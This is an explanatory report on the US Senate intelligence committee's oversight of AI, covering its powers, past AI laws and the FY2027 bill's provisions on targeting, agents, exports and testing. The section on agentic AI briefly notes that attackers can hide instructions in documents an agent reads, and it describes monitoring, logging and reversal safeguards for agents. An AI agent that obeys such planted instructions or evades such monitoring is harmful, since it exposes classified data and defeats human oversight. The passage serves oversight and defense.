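# The US Senate Select Committee on Intelligence and artificial intelligence

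## What the committee is and how it oversees secret agencies

The US Senate Select Committee on Intelligence oversees the intelligence community, the 18 government agencies and offices that collect or analyze intelligence. They include the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The Director of National Intelligence (DNI) coordinates the community's work. Each year the committee writes the Senate's version of the intelligence authorization act, the law that authorizes intelligence spending and sets rules for the agencies. It also holds hearings, reviews nominees and demands information, mostly behind closed doors.

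Artificial intelligence (AI) concerns the committee as a tool of both the agencies and their adversaries. The committee's bill for fiscal year 2027, S. 4615, has a title on AI whose eleven sections range from the use of AI in choosing targets for lethal strikes to the export of AI chips. In its *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the committee also complains that foreign adversaries have used American AI to generate synthetic media (fake or altered text, images, audio and video) for influence campaigns.

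### Origins, members and leaders

The Senate created the committee on May 19, 1976, by passing Senate Resolution 400 by 72 votes to 22. Kaiser (1978), in *Legislative History of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, traced similar proposals back to the mid-1950s and called the new committee's authority over intelligence budgets and legislation unprecedented. Until 1976, a few senior senators on the Armed Services and Appropriations committees had loosely supervised the CIA. Then the Church Committee, a temporary panel led by Senator Frank Church of Idaho, documented CIA plots to kill foreign leaders, the secret opening of Americans' mail and the surveillance of lawful political groups. Resolution 400 gave supervision to one permanent committee and transferred the Church Committee's files to it. The resolution's amended text, reprinted in the U.S. Senate's *United States Senate Manual,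 116th Congress*, includes in its stated purpose "vigilant legislative oversight" to keep intelligence work within the Constitution and the law.

The resolution allows the committee up to fifteen members. It reserves eight seats for members of four other committees (Appropriations, Armed Services, Foreign Relations and Judiciary), with one senator from each party for each committee. Up to seven more members come from the Senate at large, and the majority party gets one more of these seats than the minority. The committee has since grown, but the majority party's margin is still one seat. Seventeen senators voted on the 2027 bill, nine Republicans and eight members of the Democratic caucus.

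The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence has a vice chairman, chosen by the minority leader, who acts for the chairman in the chairman's absence. On an ordinary Senate committee, the leading minority member is called the "ranking member", and another majority senator presides when the chairman is away. The vice chairman also controls at least 40 percent of the staff budget and can sign subpoenas that the committee has authorized. Outsiders cannot check what either party reports about a secret program, so it matters that both parties have staff who can examine it. Daniel Inouye, a Democrat, and Howard Baker, a Republican, were the first chairman and vice chairman, and their names appear at the top of the committee's *Rules of Procedure for the Select Committee on Intelligence* (1976).

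Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, became chairman in 2021. Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, replaced him in January 2025 after Republicans won the Senate, and Warner became vice chairman. Democrats won the Senate back on November 3, 2026, and Warner is in line to chair the committee again from January 2027, as Pope (2026) reported in *Both Virginia senators likely to be chairmen of important committees*.

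That is an expectation so far. Majority parties generally choose committee chairs by seniority, party rules and internal votes, with seniority counting most, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *Democrats Flip the Senate*. But Resolution 400 has the majority leader alone choose this committee's chairman at the start of each Congress. In November 2026, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland was challenging Chuck Schumer of New York for majority leader. Virginia Scope's *Warner does not commit to Schumer as Democratic leader* (2026) reports that Warner, just re-elected by almost 23 points, declined on November 10 to back Schumer and expected a Democratic majority of 56 to 44.

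### What the committee can and cannot compel

The authorization bill is the committee's strongest tool because agencies must obey it, though only once Congress passes it and the president signs it. It can create an office, forbid a practice, set a deadline or order a report.

The committee can authorize intelligence programs but cannot fund them. An authorization act permits a program and sets how much Congress may spend on it, while an appropriations act, which the Appropriations committees write, supplies the money. An AI program that the committee authorizes therefore gets no money unless the appropriators also fund it. Resolution 400 bars the Senate from appropriating money for intelligence unless it has already passed an authorization for that year, except through continuing resolutions, the stopgap bills that keep the government running when regular budgets are late.

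The amounts for particular programs are mostly secret. The public gets only a few totals each year, including the administration's request for the National Intelligence Program, which was $81.9 billion for fiscal year 2027. The breakdown is in a classified annex to the committee's report. The annex contains a Schedule of Authorizations and further directions to the agencies. The bill incorporates the schedule by reference, which gives it "the legal status of public law" even though the public cannot read it. The report describes only the schedule as having that status, so the annex's other directions presumably carry the same weight as directions in the public report. The annex goes to the president and to both chambers' Appropriations committees. Any senator may read it under the committee's rules, but may not discuss it outside a closed session.

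This means outsiders can't add up what the agencies plan to spend on AI, or know whether the annex has instructions on AI that the public text lacks. There is also little public record of disputes over the annex. In May 2026 Cotton ruled that two annex amendments from Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, had missed a filing deadline. The committee upheld the ruling by 9 votes to 8, and nothing in the published record shows what the amendments would have done.

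A committee report explains the bill section by section, then has pages of "Committee Comments and Direction" addressed to named officials. Those pages are not part of the bill, so neither chamber amends them, the president does not sign them, and they have no statutory force. Agencies mostly comply anyway because the same senators will write next year's bill. Many of the deadlines in the 2026 report run from the bill's enactment, so they never start if the bill fails.

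Some demands appear in both the bill and the report's directions. Section 709 of the 2027 bill would require the DNI to analyze the risks of an AI export at least 90 days before the Secretary of Commerce licenses it. The directions repeat this demand, list six things each analysis should cover, and extend the 90-day rule to any agreement on AI with a foreign government, which the report's summary of section 709 does not mention. If section 709 were dropped in negotiation, the directions would remain, but only as a request backed by pressure. Other directions have no counterpart in the bill. One tells the CIA to speed up the declassification of the Church Committee's records, which are eligible for release from October 2026, and supports using AI tools to do it.

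The committee uses hearings to get answers, and its formal powers appear broad. It can subpoena witnesses and documents, take depositions and put people under oath. Officials speak on the public record at open hearings, such as those the committee held in 2024 on foreign threats to elections. They can discuss classified details at closed hearings, but the public usually learns little more than that these took place.

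Resolution 400 expresses only the "sense of the Senate" that agency heads should keep the committee "fully and currently informed", including about significant operations they are planning, and should hand over documents on request. Congress gave the duty to inform the intelligence committees legal force in 1980 by adding it to the National Security Act. The resolution expressly provides that informing the committee is not a precondition for going ahead, so the committee cannot veto an operation or a new AI system.

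On paper, the committee has the unusual power to vote to publish classified information that the executive branch wants kept secret. It must first notify and consult the Senate's two party leaders, then notify the president, who has five days to object personally and in writing. If the president objects, the committee or the two leaders together can refer the matter to the full Senate, which debates it in closed session and votes in open session without revealing what the vote is about. A senator who leaks classified information faces an ethics investigation and possibly expulsion.

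Confirmations give the committee leverage. It holds hearings on the president's civilian nominees for Senate-confirmed posts in the intelligence community, and it is generally the only committee that can report their nominations to the full Senate. Nominees have good reason to promise cooperation, and a promise made under oath is useful later, but the committee cannot dismiss anyone who breaks it. The committee has less leverage over the director of the NSA, a post that matters a great deal for AI because the agency houses the AI Security Center, which works to protect AI systems from foreign theft, sabotage and misuse. When the nominee for director is a serving officer, the Armed Services Committee considers the nomination first. The intelligence committee then has 30 days to act before the nomination proceeds without it.

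A senator can send a letter without a committee vote, but the recipient does not have to answer it. Letters are therefore the natural tool of a vice chairman who lacks the votes for a subpoena. In a letter on August 4, 2026, Warner and four other Democratic senators pressed the Trump administration on how it judges the national security risk of frontier models, the most capable AI models, and on an executive order that set up voluntary reviews of such models before release. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Senator Warner, 2026) announced the letter.

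### From committee vote to agency practice

Section 702 of the 2027 bill would require the Director of National Intelligence to review how the intelligence community uses AI in the lethal targeting cycle, report to the congressional intelligence committees, and issue policies to reduce the risks found. Several steps remain before these requirements can take effect.

The committee took up the bill on May 20, 2026, starting from a joint text by Cotton and Warner. It adopted 22 amendments in one block and approved the amended bill by 14 votes to 3. The public report followed on August 5. At about this stage, if a bill touches another committee's jurisdiction, that committee's chairman can ask to have it for ten days on which the Senate is in session, with five more if a party leader requests them. That committee can propose amendments but cannot rewrite the text. Provisions on the DNI's office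 and the CIA are exempt.

The Senate then negotiates with the House, whose own intelligence committee writes its own bill, and negotiators drop or weaken some provisions. Congress usually passes the agreed text as part of the defense authorization act, the annual military policy law, because it reliably passes that law and seldom finds floor time for a separate intelligence bill. For example, the 2027 bill would amend "section 6604" of the 2026 intelligence act, and the section number is that high because the 2026 act is one division of a far larger law.

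The DNI does not have to conduct a review until the president signs the bill. The resulting policies and the report to the committee may both be classified. If the report is late or contains little, the committee has to hold a hearing, question the next nominee or write a stricter provision the following year.

### Where its remit over AI ends

Resolution 400 gives the committee jurisdiction over the DNI's office, the CIA and the intelligence activities of every other department. The committee can therefore set rules for how an agency buys, tests or uses an AI model, and it can order the NSA to share threat information with the companies that build frontier models. Other committees mostly handle rules for those companies' products.

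Much of that falls to the Commerce Committee. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Primer for Congress* (2025) lists interstate commerce, science and technology policy, the Federal Trade Commission and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) under the committee's jurisdiction. NIST hosts the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which works on voluntary standards for AI. The bill to authorize the center in law is also part of the committee's business. In September 2025, a Commerce subcommittee examined the administration's national AI plan at a hearing published as *AI've Got a Plan* (2025). Ted Budd, who presided, and Todd Young, who attended, also sit on the intelligence committee.

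The committee's jurisdiction is harder to separate from that of Armed Services, since the NSA and several other intelligence agencies belong to the Department of Defense. The resolution's definition of intelligence activities excludes tactical military intelligence that serves no national policymaking function. An AI tool that helps a battalion find an enemy gun therefore belongs to Armed Services, while one that helps the CIA or the NSA develop a target falls under the intelligence committee. A real system may well do both. Export licenses also involve more than one committee. The Department of Commerce grants them and the Senate Banking Committee oversees export controls, but section 709 would require an intelligence assessment before each AI license is granted. Plans for AI testing overlap as well. Section 704 of the 2027 bill would open an NSA test-bed to outside researchers for AI security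 work, including tests of models before release, while the Commerce bill would create test-beds with the national laboratories.

### The proposed select committee on AI

AI is spread over so many committees that several Democrats want a new one. On November 19, 2026, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked both candidates for majority leader, Schumer and Van Hollen, to consider a Select Committee on AI with the "power and resources" to help the Senate keep pace (Hickenlooper, 2026). He wrote that it could complement the existing committees. The letter lists policies that the next leader should pursue, including outside evaluation of AI models, protection against cyber and biological risks, and possibly a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human control. It does not define the new committee's jurisdiction or assign these policies to it.

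By early September, Ruben Gallego of Arizona had made a more specific proposal. The Office of Senator Gallego's *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee* describes a body with members and leaders from both parties, subpoena power and a duty to produce legislative recommendations. It would hold hearings on national security and look at jobs, children, consumers, privacy, civil rights, elections, critical infrastructure and energy. The intelligence committee already works on national security and elections. A committee that recommends laws would still be weaker than the intelligence committee, which the Senate created in 1976 and which can report its own bills and authorize funding. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a similar committee on September 29, as Keith (2026) reported in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*.

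Van Hollen responded to Hickenlooper with a different design. He would set up a bipartisan joint committee and strengthen the oversight powers of existing committees, as Giella (2026) reported in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*. The Senate faced a similar choice over intelligence in 1976, when Resolution 400 required the new committee to study whether a joint committee with the House would be better and to report by July 1977. The two chambers still have separate intelligence committees.

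## AI rules already in law, and what the agencies did with them

### The September 2023 hearing

The committee held an open hearing on AI and national security on September 19, 2023, and published the transcript as *Advancing Intelligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The witnesses were Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook's owner, Meta; Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who studies Chinese AI; and Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank. No intelligence official testified. Warner presided, with Marco Rubio of Florida as vice chairman.

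The sharpest disagreement was over open models, whose developers publish the trained weights so that others can download and adapt them. LeCun argued that basic AI models would become common infrastructure, like the internet, and would be safer if open because more people would find and fix their faults. He wanted Congress to avoid outlawing openness, but not to require it. Warner replied that social media companies had also promised to democratize access and work out the safeguards later. He had warned in his opening statement that published weights help foreign governments as well as startups and researchers. Ding favored open standards for basic architecture but doubted that openness was the best way to limit harm from powerful models. He noted that a company that keeps a model on its own servers can set rules for its users, and that Chinese developers could not use ChatGPT.

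LeCun said that before Meta released its Llama 2 model, a separate team spent thousands of hours trying to make it produce dangerous content, and outside hackers then tried too. Warner thought this sounded appropriate, but doubted that similar tests would have revealed Facebook's harms before its launch. He also questioned whether companies alone should weigh the risks.

Ding and Senator James Lankford of Oklahoma disagreed about research ties with China. Ding thought the United States gained more from open research networks than it lost through leaks. He gave the example of satellites, where American export controls had sent Chinese companies to European suppliers. Lankford answered that satellites were a developed technology, while a partner in AI research would see new advances almost as they happened.

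Senators learned less about the agencies' own use of AI, because the witnesses were outsiders giving their views on what the agencies should do, and only officials could have described current use. Wyden asked who would be responsible if AI informed a surveillance decision and an agency illegally spied on an American. LeCun said this was outside his expertise. Wyden also asked who would answer for faulty analysis, and Jensen said agencies must hold particular people accountable for certifying each model, including which questions it can be used for and with what confidence. Rubio asked how to make AI-assisted analysis a sound basis for policy, and Ding recommended keeping a human in the loop. Martin Heinrich of New Mexico asked how to exploit the government's data. Jensen replied that the data was scattered across bureaucracies in incompatible forms, and that contracts should require vendors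 to use standard formats.

### Section 6702 and the policies it requires

The agencies were already subject to an AI law at the time of the hearing. Section 6702 of the 2023 intelligence authorization act (50 U.S.C. 3334m), in force since December 23, 2022, requires the DNI to set policies, standards and procedures for how the agencies buy, develop and use AI. The stated purpose is "to accelerate and increase the adoption" of AI, and the policies must follow the intelligence community's AI ethics principles. The DNI must also give agencies budget guidance for AI, and each agency head must name a senior official to lead the agency's AI work.

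The original section set no deadline for the policies and did not require an inventory of AI uses, which came later from the DNI's office. A companion provision of the 2023 act covers information technology purchases in general. Before signing or renewing a contract, an agency head must certify that the system can work with new technologies such as AI, that the agency has reviewed it thoroughly, and that no alternative is better. The head must also explain any choice of an outdated version. The DNI can exempt agencies for security or operational reasons.

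Section 7513 of the 2024 act made section 6702 much more specific. It gave the DNI until December 22, 2024, to establish policies that:

- define common terms for AI and machine learning;
- set minimum guidelines for evaluating models, including when to retrain or retire them, how to audit them and when to test them against attack;
- track which other systems are affected when an agency retrains or retires a model;
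- set minimum documentation for AI bought from outside companies;
- set minimum standards for documenting synthetic or altered training data; and
- guide agencies in adapting models that someone else has trained.

The DNI must review or revise each policy every year.

### What the agencies wrote

The best public evidence of compliance is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which binds the whole intelligence community. In May 2024, The Washington Times (2024) reported that officials were drafting AI rules with minimum standards for all 18 agencies. Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, signed the directive on January 17, 2025, 26 days after the deadline and three days before the change of administration.

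The directive cites section 6702 as part of its legal authority, so the law had some effect. But the directive also carries out a national security memorandum on AI that President Joe Biden issued in October 2024, so the White House might have produced similar rules without the statute. The Trump administration later made technical amendments to the directive to reflect its orders against diversity programs, but did not withdraw it at that point.

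Under the directive, the DNI appoints a chief AI officer for the intelligence community, and each agency had 30 days to name its own. These officers sit on a joint council. Agencies must audit their AI periodically and list every model in a central registry once the chief AI officer designates the registry. They must also keep an inventory of AI uses and systems that fall under restrictions. An agency can waive a minimum safeguard, but it must normally report the waiver to the community's chief AI officer within three days.

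Some of the rules deal with problems specific to secret work. If an AI system could reveal or recreate classified data it has been exposed to, its output normally takes the highest classification of that data. Agencies must tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless secrecy prevents it. The directive partly answers Wyden's question from 2023. Intelligence personnel remain accountable for analysis and decisions that draw on AI, but each agency must set its own process for identifying who is accountable when a system produces a bad result.

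The directive came after the deadline and leaves out some of what section 7513 requires. It defines AI but not a wider list of terms. It requires testing and audits but does not specify when an agency should retrain or retire a model. It repeats much of the statute's wording on training data and makes the community's chief data officer responsible for writing the standards. It leaves the contents of the registry to the chief AI officer. Later guidance may have filled these gaps.

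The committee has since tried to abolish the chief data officer's post, which Congress created in the 2023 act alongside section 6702. If it succeeds, someone else will have to take over the training-data standards.

Outsiders can't easily check whether agencies follow the directive. The registry is for use within the intelligence community, and agencies give their inventories and waivers to its chief AI officer. The DNI's civil liberties officer reports to the DNI on AI oversight at least once a year. The directive does not require any of these records to be published. The chief AI officer positions seem to have lasted. A version of section 6702 on congress.wiki refers to AI officers "designated under subsection (e)", wording absent from the earlier text, which suggests that Congress has since written them into the law.

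### The Innovation Unit

The 2024 act also provided for an Intelligence Community Innovation Unit (50 U.S.C. 3034c) to help agencies find and adopt new commercial technology, including AI. Section 410 of the committee's 2026 bill would have repealed the provisions for the unit and several other offices (Senate Intelligence Committee, *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*, 2025), but Congress did not enact that repeal.

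The committee tried again in its *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Section 303(b) would have the DNI close the unit within 90 days of enactment. The order to "wind down the operations" of the unit implies that it has some, but this is weak evidence because the bill uses the same words for a foreign languages program. The bill's section-by-section summary gives no reason for the repeal and doesn't describe the unit's work. Both bills came from a committee under Cotton that wanted to shrink the DNI's office, so the repeal may have had little to do with the unit's performance.

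### The 2025 act and the AI Security Center

Section 6504 of the 2025 act, which became law in December 2024, established the AI Security Center within the NSA. The agency had already announced the center in September 2023, so the act gave an existing office a basis in law, which means a later NSA director cannot simply close it.

The committee had wanted more. Its version, described in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025* (2024), had four main AI sections:

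- Section 504 would have required the president to set up procedures for sharing information about threats to, and from, AI systems.
- Section 505 would have created the center and had it run a research test-bed, a secure environment in which academic and private researchers could study the security of AI systems.
- Section 510 would have added AI flaws to the national database of software vulnerabilities and created a second database for companies' voluntary reports of AI incidents.
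- Section 511 would have banned tampering with the technical measures that show whether media is authentic, with civil penalties enforced by the attorney general.

Negotiators kept the center but apparently dropped the test-bed. In July 2025 the committee proposed that the "existing" center establish one, which would have been unnecessary if the 2025 act had already required it. The vulnerability and media sections also appear to have been dropped. They would have reached well beyond the intelligence agencies by giving work to civilian agencies and regulating private conduct. Section 701 of the 2027 bill again addresses intelligence sharing on AI, which suggests that Congress either dropped section 504 or did not settle the matter.

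### The 2026 act

Warner, by then vice chairman, wrote all five AI sections in the committee's 2026 bill. The committee adopted them by voice vote in July 2025 as part of a large block of amendments. Negotiators then changed the list considerably, as Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) shows.

| Subject | Committee's bill, July 2025 | Outcome, December 2025 |
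|---|---|---|
| AI Security Center | Section 607: a test-bed for security research with frontier AI firms and researchers | Section 6601 concerns AI security guidance; the test-bed is back in the 2027 bill |
| Buying and using AI | Section 608: apply the civilian agencies' AI procurement policies of April 2025 | Section 6602: identify reusable systems and track performance |
| High-impact AI systems | Section 609: special requirements | No separate section |
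| Publicly available models | Section 610: the usual oversight for models "used for intelligence purposes" | Section 6603: covers models "hosted in classified environments" |
| Training data | Section 611: revise guidance on acquiring and using foundation models | A non-binding statement of the committees' view |
| DeepSeek | No section | Section 6604: remove it from national security systems |

Directive 505 mostly exempts free public AI that an agency uses unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else. The committee wanted its usual oversight to cover any public model used for intelligence purposes, wherever it ran. Judging by its title, Section 6603 as enacted is narrower and covers only models that agencies host on classified systems. If so, most of the rules would still not apply when an analyst puts an unclassified question to a free public chatbot.

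Section 611, on training data, lost its legal force. Public models are trained on text that contains information about Americans, and agencies face legal limits when they "collect" such information. The section would have clarified that examining a model's training data should not determine whether using the model counts as collection. This would presumably have removed a reason for agencies to avoid examining the data.

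The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act* replaces section 611 with a "sense of the Committees" that is not legally binding. It encourages agencies to evaluate training data and model weights before adopting a system and, where practicable, to avoid public models found to contain Americans' information that the vendor obtained unlawfully.

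Section 6602 requires the intelligence community's chief information officer to identify commonly used AI systems that other agencies could reuse with little change. It also requires each agency head to track and evaluate the performance of the AI that the agency buys or builds. According to the explanatory statement, this should include at least documenting where training data came from, testing systems in real-world conditions, setting conditions for retraining or retiring them, and checking after purchase that they achieve their purpose. Some of these items closely resemble the policies due in December 2024, so the committees evidently did not think the earlier law and directive were enough.

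The 2026 act also bars agencies from directing vendors to alter models to favor a particular viewpoint, according to *Intelligence Authorization Act FY26*, a summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft.

The explanatory statement gives some reason to worry about compliance in general. The 2025 act required the DNI and the secretary of defense to set up a working group on the lessons of the war in Ukraine. A year later they had not done so, and the committees complained that the agencies had ignored repeated inquiries. The committees made no similar complaint about AI in the published statement, but this is only mildly reassuring because they could have put one in the classified annex.

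### The ban on DeepSeek

At the 2023 hearing, Ding had advised senators not to overhype Chinese AI, since ChatGPT beat Chinese models even on Chinese-language prompts. Two years later, Congress was concerned enough about one Chinese developer, DeepSeek, to require agencies in Section 6604 to remove its application and any successors from their national security systems. These are the government computer systems used for intelligence, military and other classified work.

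According to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*, an entry in a database of AI laws, the DNI had 60 days from enactment to develop standards and guidelines for removing DeepSeek. Congress enacted the law on December 18, 2025, so they were due by February 16, 2026. Agencies may still use DeepSeek for national security purposes and research if they take steps to limit the risk, which lets analysts study a rival's model. It is not publicly clear whether the DNI met the deadline or how many systems had DeepSeek.

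The ban is narrower than the one the same defense act imposes on the Department of Defense. Section 1532 bars the department from using or acquiring AI from DeepSeek and its backer, the Chinese investment firm High Flyer, and also covers systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The NSA and the other intelligence agencies within the department therefore face both bans. The CIA is outside the department, so only the intelligence act's rule on DeepSeek applies to it.

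## The AI provisions of the 2027 bill

### Status in December 2026

As of December 5, 2026, the AI sections of the 2027 bill are still proposals. The defense authorization act usually includes the intelligence bill. The House passed its version of the act on July 22 by 216 votes to 212, with most Democrats opposed because of the war in Iran, according to *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026). Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version the week before for the same reason. The full Senate had apparently not passed a version by mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House's bill with a text that only the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved.

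A final text now seems close. On December 4, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the package could be released within days. Until then, outsiders can't tell whether it includes the intelligence act, or which of the eleven AI sections in Title VII survived talks with the House. Recent precedent is discouraging for the committee, since negotiators apparently dropped or narrowed most of its AI sections in both 2024 and 2025.

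### Lethal targeting

Intelligence agencies help choose military targets by finding places of interest, tracking people's routines and reviewing proposed strikes for the risk to civilians. Section 702 of the Senate Intelligence Committee's bill would have the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) examine how AI contributes to this work. The DNI would have 60 days from enactment to review the agencies' policies and 90 days to review every workflow in which AI informs lethal targeting. The National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts under the DNI, would look for ways frontier models could introduce bias or mistakes. It would have to identify where and why each error arises and propose a check to catch it.

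A report to the congressional intelligence committees would be due within 180 days. It would list the AI tools, their tasks, how much autonomy each has, and whether a human must review the output before an agency circulates it. It would also explain whether users learn about a tool's limits, such as the date its training data ends or the databases it can't search. The main report must be unclassified, but the bill doesn't require anyone to publish it. The bill also allows a classified annex, which would presumably contain most of the detail about real systems.

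Section 702 calls for information on whether agencies require human review, but does not itself require such review or restrict the use of AI. It leaves the DNI to decide which new policies are appropriate.

Section 706 goes further by requiring labels. Within 60 days, the DNI would have to set a labeling policy for any agency whose intelligence could reasonably help with lethal targeting. Suppose, as an invented example, that an AI system at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery, flags a building as a likely rocket store. The label would have to state:

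- that an AI system helped produce the finding;
- which system or model it was;
- what the system did, in this case detecting and classifying buildings in satellite images; and
- whom to ask about its data, access and performance, such as the agency's chief AI officer.

An analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency then combines the image with intercepted phone calls and writes up the building as a possible target. The label must stay prominent for that analyst and for anyone else who handles the data on an intelligence community system, including a military planner.

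The label would not have to give the system's error rate or its confidence about this building, or say whether a human had checked the image. The requirement also applies only within the intelligence community's systems, so if the planner copies the coordinates into a separate military system, section 706 does not require the label to go with them. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona, a Democrat, wrote the provision. His office's *Kelly Secures AI Oversight Provisions in Annual Intelligence Bill* describes the label as visible to all users, including military personnel, and as a prompt for extra checks. Section 706 guarantees that visibility only for people working on intelligence systems, which is a serious gap if the final decision to strike is made elsewhere.

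Section 706 would add the model, the task and the contact to the disclosure that the DNI's 2025 directive already requires. Unlike the directive, it has no exception for secrecy. The labeling policy would be due a month before the workflow review, so the DNI might have to write the policy before knowing everywhere labels are needed.

Section 707 would have the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the intelligence agencies, study and simulate how the agencies' use of AI could contribute to unintended escalation with another country.

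### AI agents and new uses

Section 703 would add rules for agentic AI systems, which choose and carry out actions on computers, data or outside services to reach an objective. A chatbot that only advises a human would not count. Agencies control access to secrets by checking each person's identity, clearance and need to know. Those checks may not work for an agent, because it acts for someone else and may gather data from many systems at once.

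The DNI would have a year to review whether existing access controls are adequate. The review would have to cover how well AI agents can identify themselves as non-human, how a person's clearance should pass to an agent acting on that person's behalf, and whether each action can be traced to a cleared individual.

Until the review is complete, the DNI could not let any "external department or agency" use the intelligence community's information in an agent, though the intelligence agencies could keep using their own agents. The Department of Commerce, for example, would have to wait to use an agent that checks export applications against intelligence reports. The bill doesn't define "external", so it is unclear whether the rule would cover military commands, which rely heavily on intelligence but are mostly outside the intelligence community. The bill provides no waiver, and a late review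 would prolong the ban. This is probably the strictest rule in Title VII, yet the committee report's summary of section 703 omits it.

The DNI would then issue guidance on agents with the heads of the NSA and the two agencies responsible for spy satellites and imagery. The bill lists safeguards that the DNI must consider:

- Agencies would log each action an agent takes on their information, along with the inputs behind it.
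- They would have ways to reverse actions that are unauthorized or put information at risk.
- They would monitor agents continuously for security incidents and unexpected behavior.
- Anyone feeding an agency's information into an agent would document which other systems the agent can reach, with what permissions and for which missions.

Logging inputs matters because an attacker can hide instructions in a document that an agent reads, and a record of the agent's actions alone would not reveal why it went wrong. An agency can reverse some of an agent's actions, such as deleting a file, but not others, such as sending a secret to the wrong person. The DNI only has to "consider" these safeguards, so the final guidance could omit some of them.

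Section 703 also has provisions for AI in general. The intelligence community's chief AI officer would set up a process to check that agencies' tests keep pace with the systems they are testing, and another to track security incidents. Outside targeting, the officer would only study whether agencies should label intelligence that AI has generated or materially altered.

Section 705 would require the DNI to send the congressional intelligence committees a classified report every 180 days until October 2032. The report would cover any "novel" use of AI that an agency is considering for the following year. A use is novel if the capability is missing from the agency's inventory, if the use would break a restriction in that inventory, or if it counts as high-impact under executive branch policy. For each use, the report would describe the risks, expected benefits, safeguards, any extra costs,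 tests already done and tests still needed.

The second of these categories would warn the committee when an agency is considering departing from its own limits. But an administration could shrink the high-impact category by changing its definition. An agency could also think of a new use for AI and deploy it in the six months between reports.

### Sharing threats, testing models and disclosing flaws

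Section 701 would have the NSA's AI Security Center run a three-year pilot to share intelligence with AI companies about foreign threats. These include model theft, attempts to copy a model's abilities by systematically extracting them, sabotage of training data, and foreign use of American AI for hacking, weapons design or influence campaigns.

According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's summary, the pilot is for frontier developers. The bill's definition, however, covers anyone who develops, deploys or operates AI models or critical infrastructure for them, but only if they provide those services to an intelligence agency or the Department of Defense. A leading developer without such a customer would be left out. The definition also requires participants to be US citizens, which is odd wording for a program aimed at companies.

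The pilot could not set standards, requirements or even best practices for developing or deploying AI. The NSA could not use it to favor one company over another in government contracts, or exclude a company for its political views. Companies could use the intelligence only to detect, prevent or limit malicious foreign activity. Information they give the government in return would be exempt from public records laws. The exemption should make companies more willing to report attacks, but also make the program harder for outsiders to judge.

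The committee directs the National Counterintelligence and Security Center and the Federal Bureau of Investigation to set up threat briefings and two-way exchanges with AI vendors, academics and nonprofit researchers. It says it has repeatedly heard of a gap in the government's contact with leading AI companies about these threats. It favors faster security clearances or one-time access to classified information for leading vendors and researchers.

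Section 704 revives the test-bed that the committee has sought since 2024. The AI Security Center would subsidize researchers' access and could let them test a company's model before release, but only if the company consents. Following the center's advice would be voluntary. Researchers could generally publish their results unless doing so would expose classified or proprietary information.

The section directs the NSA to use resources provided under section 5.2 of Executive Order 14110 as much as practicable. President Biden issued that order in 2023, and President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025. Section 5.2 ordered, among other things, a pilot of a national pool of computing power and data for AI researchers. The committee first proposed the test-bed while the order was in force, so the reference is probably left over from an earlier draft. The outdated reference would not cancel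 the NSA's duty to open the test-bed, but the agency might have to find the computing power elsewhere. The public text sets aside no money for it.

Section 710 would give the NSA director 90 days to report whether the Vulnerabilities Equities Process can handle flaws in AI systems, including ways to steal a model, poison its training data or get around its safety controls. Under that process, set out in a 2017 policy, agencies jointly decide whether to tell a vendor about a flaw the government has found or keep it secret for intelligence use. If the process can't handle AI flaws, and the public interest warrants reviewing them this way, the director would have 30 days to set up a process that can. The section does not require the government to disclose any particular flaw.

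The director would also brief the committees on software flaws that AI systems discover. Keeping a flaw secret makes more sense if others are unlikely to find it soon. The committee wants to know whether that calculation changes when hackers use AI to find flaws faster.

Section 708 would have IARPA test what happens when an adversary's AI system interacts directly with the agencies' own AI.

### Exports and banned models

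Section 709 would require a risk assessment 90 days before an export license for advanced AI chips, chipmaking equipment, or the weights of American models. Both the bill's text and the committee's directions also call for an assessment before any agreement on AI with a foreign government. Each assessment would go to the president and the congressional intelligence committees.

The bill lists ten subjects for each assessment, including the recipient country's own export controls, its ties to China and Russia, any suspected past transfers to them, and whether it might use the technology for domestic surveillance. Another is whether the export would strengthen American dominance in AI, so an assessment could provide reasons for a sale as well as against it.

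The president could still approve an export after a strongly negative assessment, but the committee would know about the risks beforehand. In its report, the committee says it knows of no formal mechanism that currently ensures this. It argues that a single bad decision could weaken American military and intelligence advantages for years and would be hard to reverse.

The requirement would cause delays, because analysts would have to write an assessment for each license or find a lawful way to group them. The bill endorses exporting American AI to trusted allies, yet it makes no exception for them or for small shipments.

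The defense bill may also limit chip sales outright. By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to add three export-control bills, according to Faisal. One would stop sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that Scott, chairman of the Banking Committee, endorsed the measures on December 3. If the Blackwell ban passes, section 709 would matter most for weaker chips and for sales to other countries, from which technology could still reach China.

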